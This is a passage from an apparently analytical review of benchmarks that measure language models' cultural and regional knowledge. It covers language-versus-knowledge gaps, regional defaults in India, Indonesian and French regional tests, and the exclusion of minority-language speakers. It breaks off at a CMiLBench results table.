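In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects. They gave about 80 models two kinds of multiple-choice question, each in a local language and in English. The culture-specific questions came mostly from local exams, and the culture-agnostic ones tested language skill. The study covered 13 locales, with one language for each, including Chinese, Arabic, Telugu and Nepali.

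The researchers could not simply compare percentages, because one set of questions might be harder than the other. They used an item response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Each model has four abilities per locale, one for each kind of question in each language. The method assumes that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged, so b cancels out when the same questions appear in two languages.

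The study then calculates three gaps:

GlobalGap = θ(culture-agnostic, local language) − θ(culture-agnostic, English)

LocalGap = θ(culture-specific, local language) − θ(culture-specific, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap estimates the language effect. LocalGap combines that effect with any advantage of asking about a culture in its own language. Subtracting GlobalGap from LocalGap is meant to leave only that advantage, which is the interaction in the earlier formula. Economists use the same method, called difference-in-differences, to study the effects of policies.

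For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages in the study with the least available text and data, the average LocalGap was −0.27 and the average GlobalGap was −1.22:

KnowledgeGap = −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a local question correctly in English. A LocalGap of −0.27 lowers this to 53% in Telugu or Nepali. If switching language hurt as much as it does on culture-agnostic questions, the chance would fall to 31%. The model still does better in English, but Zhang and colleagues call the much smaller drop on local questions a masked advantage, because weak language skill hides it in the raw scores.

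They found the same pattern almost everywhere. In their main results, GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was never positive, while KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and locale. The advantage was visible without correction in Chinese and French (average LocalGap +0.48 and +0.42) and in most results for the four commercial models, which had some of the smallest language penalties.

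A model's country of origin also mattered. On Chinese questions, Chinese models had an average KnowledgeGap of 1.44, compared with 0.74 for the others. Extra training in a language did not reliably increase the KnowledgeGap. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all did better on local questions in that language than in English, but only the Greek and Polish ones had a larger KnowledgeGap than general models.

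### How far can the correction be trusted?

The subtraction works only if, without any cultural advantage, changing the language would lower scores equally on both kinds of question. That is doubtful if one set is more technical. A Telugu question about biochemistry may contain terms that a model has rarely seen in Telugu, while a question about a festival may use common words. The general questions would then overstate how much the change of language lowers scores on the local ones, and KnowledgeGap would be too large.

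Translation could bias the result in the same direction. The culture-agnostic questions were originally in English and were translated into the local languages. The culture-specific questions were originally in the local languages, and a language model translated them into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score in the first set and the English score in the second, and both effects increase KnowledgeGap. A loss of 0.2 units in each set would add 0.4. To produce the whole 0.95 for Telugu and Nepali, translation would have to lower scores by nearly half a unit in each set.

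Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by paying native speakers to check the English translations and removing any the reviewers did not rate good. The reviewers rated 7% of the Nepali translations poor, the highest share for any language, and none of the Telugu ones. These checks did not cover the general questions, which came from Global-MMLU, an existing translated dataset.

Guessing is another possible source of bias. The item response model lets the chance of success fall to zero on very hard questions, although a guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. This makes language penalties look smaller on hard questions, where more of the correct answers are guesses. Suppose switching language lowers a model's true ability by one unit on both sets. If the model can answer 80% of the general questions in English without guessing, but only 40% of the local ones, guessing would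 shrink the measured penalty to about 0.91 on the general set and 0.62 on the local set. The formula would then give a KnowledgeGap of 0.29 where none exists. The researchers excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

None of these biases is obviously large enough to explain the whole result, but together they could explain a good part of it. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of country, because it never compares two countries that share a language.

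### INCLUDE-2.0 and four kinds of regional knowledge

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, provides some of the missing comparisons. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school, university, professional and licensing exams, covering 91 languages and 86 countries in 127 country-language pairs. Each question has an English translation.

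The benchmark sorts questions by how their answers depend on place:

- **Region-agnostic** questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere.
- **Region-conditional** questions have different answers under different rules, such as the voting age.
- **Region-anchored** questions concern widely documented facts about a place, such as its capital or a major war.
- **Region-embedded** questions depend on knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs or details of regional cooking.

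GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, which matched those of two human experts about 80% of the time on a sample of 100 questions. The distinction between the last two types is the least certain because it depends on judging whether English reference works cover a fact well.

The four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 percentage points lower on region-embedded than on region-anchored questions in the original languages. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 83.3% to 67.0%. The average drop was 14.4 points for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A benchmark made up mostly of questions about capitals and famous battles would therefore overstate models' local knowledge.

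INCLUDE-2.0 can also help test the masked advantage, because both its general (region-agnostic) and its local (region-embedded) questions were translated in the same direction, into English. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point higher in the original languages than in English on region-agnostic questions and 6.2 points higher on region-embedded ones, a difference of 5.2 points. The original-language advantage was larger on region-embedded questions for all 23 models with published scores for each type, by 5.2 to 12.9 points. This supports the main finding of Zhang and colleagues without relying on opposite directions of translation.

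On the general questions, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 all did slightly better in the original languages than in English, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that every model did better in English in their main results. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the direction of translation may also explain part of the difference.

The check also has weaknesses. The name of a folk instrument may lose more in translation than a mathematical term does, and people did not check all the English versions. Several of the weaker models also scored close to 25% on the hardest questions, so they had little room to fall further. Romanou and colleagues also calculated the share of questions that a model got wrong in the original language among those it answered correctly in English. This measure points the other way for 16 of 20 open-weight models, whose share was higher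 on regional questions than on region-agnostic ones, by up to 5.8 points. Lucky guesses may explain some of this, since they are more common on hard questions and often fail to recur in a second language.

On 13.6% of region-anchored and region-embedded questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. The share was 34% for Ghana, 30% for Nigeria and 25% for Ethiopia. Missing knowledge is a more likely cause of these failures than poor language skill. But on 16% of the Ethiopian questions the models did significantly worse than chance, which means many chose the same wrong option. The models may have learned the same error, or the answer key or translation may be wrong.

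### One language in several countries

INCLUDE-2.0 covers several pluricentric languages, which have more than one national standard. It pairs Spanish with 20 countries and territories, and Arabic with eight. Romanou and colleagues used these languages to ask whether the benefit of using the original language is the same everywhere it is spoken.

The benefit of using Spanish varied by country. On regional questions, models did an average of 2.3 points better in Spanish than in English for Costa Rica, but 4.4 points worse for Panama. The benefit was also clearly above the Spanish average for Cuba and Bolivia, clearly below it for Uruguay, and close to it for Spain. Results for Chinese varied too, with a benefit of 3.6 points for mainland China and a loss of 1.2 for Hong Kong.

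These figures show how much the choice of language changes each country's score, not that models have learned more about Costa Rica than about Panama. The exams also differ between countries in subject and difficulty, and Panama has only 40 regional questions, compared with 3,961 for Spain. Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing scores between countries or languages for this reason. INCLUDE-2.0 covers many countries that share a language but has no common set of questions. BLEnD uses the same questions for every country, but few of its countries share a language.

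Comparing models within one language avoids this problem, because every model answers the same questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average across the 91 languages, but another model beat it in 36 of them, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. In Dutch, GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 90.5% to 90.3%, which matters little to a user. In Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, the open-weight Gemma 3-12B led it by 47.1% to 37.1%.

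The lowest scores are especially hard to interpret. In Oromo, one of Ethiopia's languages, the small Gemma 3-4B came first with 27.0%, and Gemini scored 23.3%. Both are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the ranking means very little. The best score in Galician was only 31.7%, although the same models handle Portuguese and Spanish well and Galician is closely related to both. Faulty questions or a faulty answer key seem at least as likely an explanation as the models knowing little Galician.

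### One country in several languages

Only ten of the 86 countries in INCLUDE-2.0 have questions in more than one language: India has 14 languages, Nigeria 13, Ghana six, Ethiopia four, Kenya, Mozambique and Spain three each, and Morocco, Pakistan and Paraguay two each. The other 76 countries have one language each. Belgium's questions are only in Dutch and Canada's only in French, apart from the English translations.

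Even in the ten countries, speakers of different languages supplied different questions. Ethiopia has 1,864 questions in Amharic, 1,901 in Tigrinya, 993 in Oromo and 264 in Somali. If a model did better in Amharic than in Oromo, the reason could be the language, the subjects or the difficulty of the questions. The English translations offer a partial control. If the model also did better on the Amharic set in English, that set probably had easier questions or more familiar subjects. A direct comparison would require the same questions about Ethiopia in all four languages.

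## What do tests of regions within one country show?

*Common to Whom?* asked people in different parts of India the same questions about everyday customs, whereas the surveys covered values. Its benchmark, INDICA, was published in January 2026.

### INDICA: one questionnaire in five regions

The researchers divided India into North, South, East, West and Central regions and recruited five people from each through Prolific. Participants had to have spent more than half their lives in their region. All 25 answered the same 611 open-ended questions, giving 15,275 responses.

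The topics came from the *Outline of Cultural Materials*, a catalogue that anthropologists use to classify descriptions of societies. The researchers picked eight domains of everyday life, including food, festivals, clothing, education and traffic. They wrote sample questions, used GPT-4 to write more like them, and reviewed the results by hand. They removed questions about institutional facts, such as government policies, which are more likely to have one national answer.

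A region received a gold answer when at least four of its five participants gave equivalent responses. GPT-4o made a first assessment and two people then checked every case. The final benchmark has the 515 questions that produced a gold answer in at least one region, with 1,630 regional gold answers between them. One question asks for the most common gift to new parents:

| North | South | East | West | Central |
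|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |

Two regions count as agreeing only if their gold answers describe exactly the same practice. By this rule, East and West agree on the gift and no other pair does. If bangles counted as jewellery, North, South and Central India would also agree with one another, but still not with East and West, so no single gold answer would fit the whole country. If the same 25 people had formed one national panel, at least 12 would have named some kind of jewellery and at least 8 would have named clothes.

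All five regions had a gold answer for 132 questions, and the answers matched across all five on 52 of these (39.4%). Pairs of regions matched more often, from 60.1% for South and East to 68.3% for North and Central. A different answer in one region is enough to prevent a match across all five. If the gold answer for the main festival is Diwali in four regions and Durga Puja in the East, six of the ten pairs still match.

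Agreement between regions varied widely by topic. All five regions agreed on 12 of the 53 questions about traffic and transport, but on only two of the 109 about festivals and rituals. These totals include questions for which some regions had no gold answer, so the difference between topics partly reflects disagreement within regions.

### How much of the disagreement is regional?

*Common to Whom?* concludes that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mainly regional. The 39.4% figure behind this conclusion depends on how strictly answers are matched. The appendix compares GPT-4o's first assessments with the final ones on a slightly smaller set of cases. GPT-4o was told to count any shared idea as agreement between two regions, and it found agreement in 88% of pairs. Human reviewers, who required exactly the same practice, reduced this to 59%. The number of questions on which all five regions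 agreed fell from 75 of 106 (71%) to 49 (46%). Some of GPT-4o's judgments were mistakes, so a careful reviewer using the looser rule would probably have found a level of agreement between the two.

The rule for agreement within a region was also looser than the rule between regions. To find agreement within a region, GPT-4o was instructed to look for one idea that at least four people mentioned, so the answers "silk" and "silk and cotton" could both count toward the same regional consensus on festive fabrics. But when one region's gold answer was "silk" and another's was "silk and cotton", the regions counted as disagreeing. This makes regions look more different than they would under a single standard.

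Chance alone is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, although groups of five would sometimes disagree even without regional differences. Suppose 60% of people everywhere in India gave one answer to a question and 40% gave another. When five random groups all reached a gold answer, it would be the same one only 32% of the time, which is less often than in INDICA. But all five would reach a gold answer on only about 1% of questions, compared with 22% (132 of 611) in INDICA. With an 80–20 split, all five would reach one on 23% of questions, but they would then agree with each other 96% of the time.

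This calculation treats the participants as random draws from their regions. Five volunteers who happened to share a city, caste or religion could differ from another five for reasons unrelated to region. A more direct test would shuffle the 25 participants into random groups and apply the same rules. If regional customs differ, the mixed groups should reach fewer gold answers than the real regions did. *Common to Whom?* does not report such a comparison.

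The 39.4% also depends on the choice of participants and questions. The researchers acknowledge that Prolific may favour Indians who speak English and are often online, and that customs may differ among rural people and those who don't speak English. Every question began with "In your region", which encouraged participants to think of local practice. One sample question asked for a form of transport that other regions may not have, so answers were almost certain to differ between regions. Another asked which side of the road people drive on, where answers were almost certain to match. A different mix of questions could easily have produced 30% or 50%.

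People within each region also often disagreed. With 611 questions and five regions, INDICA could have had 3,055 regional gold answers, but only 1,630 (53%) had enough agreement to meet the four-of-five rule. This disagreement fits the surveys of values, in which most variation is within groups. The East had the fewest gold answers, 276, and the West had the most, 354. INDICA is good evidence that a single national answer is often wrong for some regions, but a regional answer may also be wrong for many of the people who live there.

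### Similar scores in every region

In the first of INDICA's two model tests, each question names a region, for example by asking about gifts to new parents in South India. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, answered each of the 1,630 questions 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the eight, judged every response correct, partly correct or incorrect.

Only 13.4% to 20.9% of responses were fully correct, but scores rose to between 49.5% and 52.6% when partly correct responses earned half a point. The difference is large mainly because the judge was told to treat any significant detail beyond the gold answer as a fault, even if it was accurate. For example, one gold answer was that pupils stay in their classroom while teachers move between rooms. A model gave this answer but received half a point because it added that some secondary schools move pupils for specialised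 subjects. The researchers examined 100 partly correct responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 contained the core of the gold answer and were marked down only for adding to it.

The fully correct rate therefore measures brevity as well as knowledge. Giving full credit to any response with at least part of the gold answer would produce scores of 82% to 89%. That would be too generous, because a model could get full credit by listing several customs even if only one was right. BLEnD's short-answer rule has a similar weakness, because it accepts a response that contains any annotator's answer.

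The models' ranking in *Common to Whom?* depends on how much credit partly correct responses earn. Raising the credit from 0.3 to 0.7 points moves Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a tie for fifth to first, and Gemini 3 Flash from seventh to second. The paper uses 0.5 points and reports that the ranking is stable at both other values, but only the scores stay close, within about four points of each other. The results are weak evidence of which model knows India best.

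Accuracy varied little by region. The share of fully correct answers differed by only three to five percentage points, with North and Central India slightly ahead, and scores that included half credit were between 49% and 54% in every region. Accuracy varied more by topic, with models fully correct on 20% to 32% of traffic questions but only 5% to 13% of questions on clothing and adornment.

### The regional default

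The second test leaves out the region. It uses 79 questions on which at least three regions had different gold answers, and asks models to choose the most appropriate answer about Indian cultural practices. The options are the regions' answers without their labels. Each model saw each question 30 times with the options in a different order. If it chose an answer that two regions shared, each region received half the credit. The researchers then compared each region's total with the total that random choices would produce:

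| Region | Average of eight models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 1.37 times the expected rate | 1.25–1.46 |
| North | 1.21 | 1.14–1.32 |
| South | 0.88 | 0.79–0.95 |
| East | 0.82 | 0.70–1.00 |
| West | 0.73 | 0.63–0.86 |

All eight models chose answers from Central and North India more often than expected, and answers from West India less often. When a user does not name a region, the models tend to present some regions' customs as those of the whole country.

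A model can have a strong default and still be equally accurate for every region. Suppose it answers the gift question correctly for all five regions when the region is named, with bangles for the South and clothes for the East. When the question names no region, the model has to give one answer. If that answer is always jewellery, the model responds as though every user lived in the North.

Equal accuracy can also come from vague knowledge. A model that replies "jewellery, clothes or sweets" for every region would earn half a point in most of them. INDICA's results look more like vague knowledge, since most responses were only partly correct and scores were close to 50% in every region. The two tests also use different questions. Regions agree on many of the 1,630 questions in the first test, so the same reply earns points in several places, while the 79 questions in the second were chosen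 because regions disagree on them.

The model's default matters for country-level benchmarks because their questions normally name only the country. A question about gifts "in India" tests which custom the model gives first. If most of the annotators come from regions that the model favours, its default will look like good knowledge of India. The same answer could be marked wrong if the annotators came from western India.

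The evidence for this default is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. A chi-square test gave p-values below 0.001 for every model, but it treated each model's roughly 2,370 choices as independent. Those choices came from asking 79 questions 30 times each, and a model will often give the same answer each time. In the extreme case where every model always did, each sample would be only 79 choices, and none of the eight results would be significant at the usual 5% level. The models agree closely, but they answered the same questions and probably learned from much of the same text, so their results are not eight independent confirmations.

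The baseline also gives each region roughly equal weight, whatever its population. A model that gave India's most widespread custom as its answer would favour practices from populous regions. That would be reasonable for a question about the whole country, but unhelpful to a user in a less populous region who wanted to know what to bring to a neighbour's house.

*Common to Whom?* suggests three causes: the web has far more text in Hindi than in other Indian languages, models break words in less common languages into less meaningful pieces, and Hindi-language media such as Bollywood dominate the image of India. The study did not test any of them. The Bollywood explanation also fits the results poorly, because the industry is based in Mumbai, in West India, the region that models chose least.

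### Indian states, Indonesian provinces and French regions

INDICA's regions are very large. Its South includes Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and several other states and territories, which differ in language, food and festivals. *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) divides India more finely, with 21,853 multiple-choice questions covering all 28 states and eight union territories. Forty annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia, a travel site, a newspaper and other websites, on subjects such as history, tourism, cuisine and dance.

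Models did worse on north-eastern states such as Sikkim, Arunachal Pradesh and Tripura, and on Bihar and Jharkhand. They did better on Delhi and Maharashtra, and in general on states with internationally known cities. Dividing the country into five regions could easily hide these differences, because a small state's weak result would have little effect on its region's average.

GPT-4o averaged 87% on these questions, far above any model's score with half credit in INDICA. But the tasks are very different, since Maji and colleagues offered four options and asked about facts already published online. GPT-4o was better at identifying which country a description fits (93%) than which Indian state (80%). This suggests that models sometimes recognise a custom as Indian without knowing which part of India it comes from, although the wrong options may also have been easier to rule out in the country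 questions.

*IndoCulture* (Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) compares 11 Indonesian provinces, from Aceh in the west to Papua in the east. The researchers hired two residents of each province to write short situations with three possible continuations. One item from North Sumatra describes two colleagues whose mothers have the same clan name, and the model must know that the colleagues cannot marry. The writers also based the wrong options on local life, so that these options might be right in another province. The final set has 2,429 items, and the annotators marked about three quarters of them as specific to one province.

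GPT-4, one of the best models in the study, answered 69.1% correctly when the prompt gave no location, 71.8% when it named Indonesia and 75.9% when it named the province. Naming the country improved accuracy less than half as much as naming the province. This is further evidence that a model may have learned a local custom but fail to use it without a cue.

Unlike in INDICA, accuracy varied widely between regions. On province-specific items, GPT-4 scored 89.4% for Bali and 81.7% for West Java, but only 63.7% for West Sumatra and 63.4% for East Java. Mahendra and colleagues suggest that models have seen more text about Bali because of tourism, and about West Java because it is close to Jakarta. Distance from the capital is at most a partial explanation, since several more remote provinces scored higher than East Java. Because the models are now old, the gaps between provinces matter more than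 the scores themselves.

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos et al., 2026) tested newer models on the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. Gemini 3 Flash wrote multiple-choice questions from French documents on subjects including the economy, transport, wildlife, language and traditions. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the questions and judged 89% of those correct. One of the most common faults was labelling a question as regional when it concerned the whole country. For the remaining questions, Claude Opus 5 judged whether the answer would stay the same if the question named a different region. If so, the question could not receive the top rating for regional specificity.

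Accuracy differed by 12 points between the best-known and least-known regions. The best of 32 smaller open-weight models answered about 76% of the 3,132 questions correctly, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 95%. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues point out that Gemini's score may be partly due to an earlier Gemini model having written the questions. Even so, the score suggests that regional facts from published documents are no longer very difficult for the strongest models, at least in a rich country with plenty of written sources. It is weaker evidence of how well they know customs that nobody has written down.

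The four projects support the same broad conclusion, that a national average can hide regional differences, but they measured different things:

| Study | Places | Source of the answers | Same questions everywhere? | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Common to Whom?* | 5 Indian regions | 5 residents per region | Yes | 3–5 points |
| Maji and colleagues | 28 Indian states, 8 territories | Websites | No | Lower for several north-eastern and eastern states |
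| Mahendra and colleagues | 11 Indonesian provinces | 2 residents per province | No | 26 points (GPT-4, province-specific items) |
| Almeida Carneiro and colleagues | 13 French regions | Documents | No | 12 points |

The three studies with larger or clearer gaps all used different questions for each place, so some of their gaps may come from differences in question difficulty. For instance, the two writers for East Java may have chosen more obscure customs than the two for Bali. GPT-4's results on items that were not specific to a province offer a partial check. It scored 87.0% on these for East Java and 93.0% for Bali, a gap of six points, compared with 26 on the province-specific items. The East Javanese items were therefore not much harder in general, and the larger gap comes mainly from the province-specific ones. It is unclear whether those customs are unusually obscure or the training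 data covers the province poorly.

INDICA avoids this problem by using the same questions for every region, but its small gaps do not prove that models know every region equally well. Its regions are broad, and giving half credit for vague answers tends to narrow the differences between regions' scores. The small gaps in INDICA could still be accurate, as could the large ones in Indonesia.

The studies also treated local disagreement differently. In Indonesia, each writer answered the other's items, and the team discarded any that the second person got wrong. This and other checks at the same stage removed 361 of 3,162 items. The reported human accuracy of 100% therefore results from the selection and does not show that everyone in a province shares the same customs. INDICA instead recorded the questions on which a region had no consensus, which is more informative about how far a custom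 extends. Similar tests are beginning to appear for other countries, such as *SaudiCulture* (2025), which covers five regions of Saudi Arabia.

### Caste, religion and village

Dividing a country into regions works well for customs that vary by place, such as harvest festivals. It works less well for differences between religions, castes, classes, or city and countryside, because these groups live in the same regions. Suppose 80% of people in every region belong to one religion and 20% to another, and the two bring different gifts to a funeral. A typical panel of five would have four people from the majority and one from the minority. Every region would have the same gold answer, and the benchmark would appear to show a national custom that a fifth of the population does not follow. Adding more regions would not change this. *Common to Whom?* acknowledges that customs may vary by religion,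 caste, gender and urban or rural residence within a region, but does not analyse these differences.

*Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five models on 12 case studies. The cases use a distinction from anthropology between a "great tradition", the written and widely known form of a culture, and the "little traditions" of particular communities. In each case the two lead to different answers, and the models had to choose an answer and explain it.

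In one case, a mechanic in a village in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman of his own caste from the same village without upsetting anyone. All five models' answers approved of the marriage. The answers reflected the rule that he should marry within his caste, but missed a rule in much of North India that a bride should come from another village. Neighbours of the same caste often belong to the same *gotra*, a group that claims a common ancestor and whose members may not marry each other. The man's state and caste were not enough to judge the marriage, because the relevant custom also depended on village life.

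In West Bengal and Kashmir, it is acceptable for Brahmins to eat meat, although many people expect members of this priestly caste to be vegetarian. All the models got this right when asked about a group of Brahmins in West Bengal. Because the custom depends on both caste and region, a benchmark that recorded only one would give the wrong answer for some people.

Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right answer in 10 of the 12 cases but gave a correct explanation in only five. GPT-4o chose the right answer in seven and also gave five correct explanations. Most cases had only two options, so some right answers were probably correct by chance, and the explanations are better evidence of the models' knowledge.

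Chhikara and colleagues then added a sentence about which tradition or region the models should consider. Llama 3.3's correct answers rose from 7 to 11, and its correct explanations from 3 to 10. As in Indonesia, a cue seems to help models use knowledge they already have. But some of the cues nearly gave away the answer. In a case about whether the bride's or the groom's family was handing over money, the added sentence mentioned bride price, a payment from the groom's family.

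Twelve cases are too few to rank models or estimate how often they miss minority customs. Recent work on oral traditions is scarce, so the researchers relied partly on old ethnographic studies, and some of the customs may have changed since then. Another case has only one accepted answer to the question of whether women have more independence in a high-ranking or a low-ranking caste. That treats a whole caste as uniform, much as a country-level benchmark treats a nation.

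Prompting in the local language did not generally help. When native speakers translated each case into a language of the area, such as Tamil, Marathi or Assamese, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave six correct answers, down from ten in English, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 stayed at seven.

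## Why are speakers of minority languages missed?

In Ethiopia's 2007 census, more people named Oromo than Amharic as their mother tongue, yet BLEnD's only Ethiopian language is Amharic. A language can have tens of millions of speakers and still not count toward its country's score. Benchmark builders usually leave these speakers out unintentionally, through a series of practical choices that each exclude some of them.

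### How speakers drop out

The first reason is that the benchmarks leave out most countries. BLEnD covers 13 and XL-SafetyBench covers ten. For every place it covers except North Korea, BLEnD had at least one co-author who came from there and could check the data as a native speaker. This is a good safeguard, but it favours places where researchers already have colleagues.

The builders then choose a primary language for each country, which can exclude even official languages. BLEnD's questions about Spain are in Spanish but not in Basque or Catalan. Its questions about Algeria are in Arabic but not in Tamazight, a Berber language that became official there in 2016.

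Recruitment narrows the group further. The BLEnD team had to recruit annotators directly for some of the benchmark's 13 languages, including Korean, Arabic and the five with very few digital resources (Assamese, Azerbaijani, Sundanese, Amharic and Hausa). All 25 people who answered for those five languages were under 40, and four of the five from Assam had a master's degree. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that most of the language experts who helped build the benchmark were academics with good English. Recruitment that starts with such people is unlikely to reach an elderly farmer, who may know more about local weddings and funerals.

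A benchmark also needs written text. In *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, three minority languages of China. They left out Zhuang, the language of China's largest minority, because they could not find enough good data, although Zhuang appears on Chinese banknotes beside the other three. Even for those three, they had to scan printed materials, run character-recognition software made for each script and have experts correct the results. Their benchmark covers only text, so it misses much of what Tibetans pass on through oral epics such as *Gesar*.

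Automatic scoring also requires software suited to each language. BLEnD's software reduces words to their base forms in most of its languages, but for Assamese the team had only a tool that splits text into words. A correct Assamese answer is therefore more likely to be marked wrong if its word endings differ from those in the expected answer.

Finally, a minority-language speaker on a panel can be outvoted. If 10% of a country's people speak a minority language, a random panel of five has a 59% chance of including none of them and less than a 1% chance of including three or more. When BLEnD asked which language Mexican schools teach besides English, four annotators said French, two said Spanish and one said Nahuatl, an indigenous language. The multiple-choice test counts only French as correct.

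Some minority customs are never among the answers that are voted on. BLEnD's questions are about "your country", so a bilingual annotator may correctly report what most people there do, even if her own family does something else.

### Peoples divided between states

Kurds live mainly in Türkiye, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and the Sámi in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Neither people has its own state, so country-level benchmarks have no separate entry for them. XL-SafetyBench covers Türkiye in Turkish and BLEnD covers Iran in Persian, but Kurds are a minority of the possible annotators in both countries. The Sámi are missing altogether because neither benchmark includes any of their four countries. Adding Norway in Norwegian would hardly help, since a random panel of five Norwegians would very rarely include a Sámi person.

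A country-level benchmark also splits up the knowledge of a people who live in more than one country. The Basque Country lies in both Spain and France, and *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one place. One of its questions asks which province contains Atxondo, a town on the Spanish side, and another asks who built a castle in Bayonne, on the French side. A country-level benchmark would put the first question under Spain and the second under France, but it would probably include neither, because few people in Madrid or Paris would know the answers.

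Other groups are a minority in one country and the majority in a neighbouring one. Millions of people in north-western Iran speak Azerbaijani, but BLEnD uses that language only for Azerbaijan. The score for Azerbaijan is a poor guide to how well a model serves them, because they attend Iranian schools and live under Iranian law. The score for Iran fits their public institutions, but it is measured in Persian, not the language they speak at home.

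### An audit of 277 benchmarks

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps like these across 277 cultural benchmarks. They recorded the benchmarks' languages, regions and subjects, then compared the benchmarks with FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two collections of web text for training language models that together contain 30.9 billion documents. They used web addresses to assign a country to about a quarter of the documents, and grouped these by language and country.

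They found no region-scoped benchmark (one made for a particular place rather than for a language in general) for 863 of the resulting language-country combinations (14.8%). In 67 of these, the language is the main one in its country. Bosnian in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, has three million documents in the collections, so a lack of text cannot explain every gap.

The 14.8% is not the share of the world's language communities without a benchmark. The detailed part of the audit covers 297 languages in nearly 6,000 language-country combinations, or about 20 countries per language. Many of these combinations are probably by-products of international websites, such as a German page on a Japanese domain, and need no cultural benchmark. This part of the audit also excludes combinations with fewer than 500 usable documents, so it misses the languages with the least writing, which are the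 most likely to lack a benchmark.

The audit also does not distinguish provinces, because its regions are countries. It would record BLEnD's questions about West Java as Sundanese in Indonesia, and those about Northern Nigeria as Hausa in Nigeria. It could list Kurdish once for each country where people publish in it, but it would count a test about Kurds in one province as covering the whole country.

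Even when a combination has a benchmark, much of its culture may not be covered. Al Ghussin and colleagues divided culture into 14 categories, such as knowledge, values and social relations, and checked each combination for benchmarks in each category. About 72% of these pairs of combination and category had none. British English, which has more documents than any other combination, had no benchmark in eight of the 14 categories. These figures are less certain than the count of 863 because the two people who labelled the benchmarks often chose different categories.

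### Three different failures

When a benchmark does include a minority language, a model can score low because it does not understand the language, because it understands the question but does not know the community's practices, or because it answers with the practices of a larger group. Someone who asks in Oromo what to bring to a neighbour's funeral might get a garbled reply, an invented custom, or good advice for an Amhara funeral. The last mistake is the hardest for an outsider to notice, because the answer is fluent and correct for many Ethiopians.

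Asking the same question in English, as in the comparisons of Amharic and English, helps to separate a language problem from missing knowledge or a default to the majority's answer. To tell the last two apart, researchers must also know the majority's custom and check whether the model's mistakes match it. Developers need different remedies for these problems. More text in the language may help with a language problem or missing knowledge, but a model that has learned both customs may only need information about which community the user belongs to.

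### Basque culture, in English and in Basque

BertaQA isolates missing knowledge fairly well. Etxaniz and colleagues collected its 4,756 three-option trivia questions in Basque and had them professionally translated into English. About half the questions concern the Basque Country, such as where Julian Retegi, a champion of the ball game Basque pelota, was born. The rest are of wider interest, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Both halves come from the same source and have a similar mix of easy and hard questions.

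GPT-4 Turbo answered 91.7% of the general questions correctly but only 72.2% of the questions on Basque topics. Across 20 models, the average scores were 79.9% and 53.3%. Each question had three options, and after correcting for guessing, GPT-4 Turbo knew about 88% of the general answers and 58% of the Basque ones. The questions were asked in English, so weak Basque cannot explain these gaps.

The researchers also tested versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model family from Meta, that had received extra training on Basque text, mostly news. With the questions in English, the largest version's score on Basque culture rose from 49.2% to 62.6%, while its score on the general questions fell from 77.7% to 73.6%. The model had learned some of the missing facts from Basque text and could use them in English. Nearly all the other models did worse when the questions were in Basque, but this one did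 better on Basque culture when asked in Basque.

The models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gaps is now mainly of historical interest. The questions also test trivia more than customs, so a model that doesn't know where Retegi was born may still give sensible advice about a Basque wedding. Because the wrong options are often other Basque places or institutions, the test rarely shows whether a model would replace a Basque custom with a Spanish or French one.

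### Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur

CMiLBench, the benchmark for three of China's minority languages, has 24,663 items in 17 tasks. Li and colleagues translated 57% of the items from Chinese benchmarks, took 11% from existing minority-language datasets, and drew the other 32% from language exams and from texts about subjects such as history, folklore and traditional medicine. They tested 14 models and gave all the instructions in Standard Chinese.

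Two of the tasks are especially useful together. Each has 1,500 multiple-choice questions per language, but one consists of general knowledge translated from Chinese, while the other concerns specialised knowledge from the minority's own texts. A third task asks open questions about the minority's culture, and a language model scores the answers. These are the results for the two models that did best on the open questions:

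| Model and language | General knowledge | Minority knowledge | Open questions on culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Tibetan | 81.9 | 53.1 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Mongolian | 71.0 | 56.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Uyghur | 84.7 | 61.7 | 49.5 |
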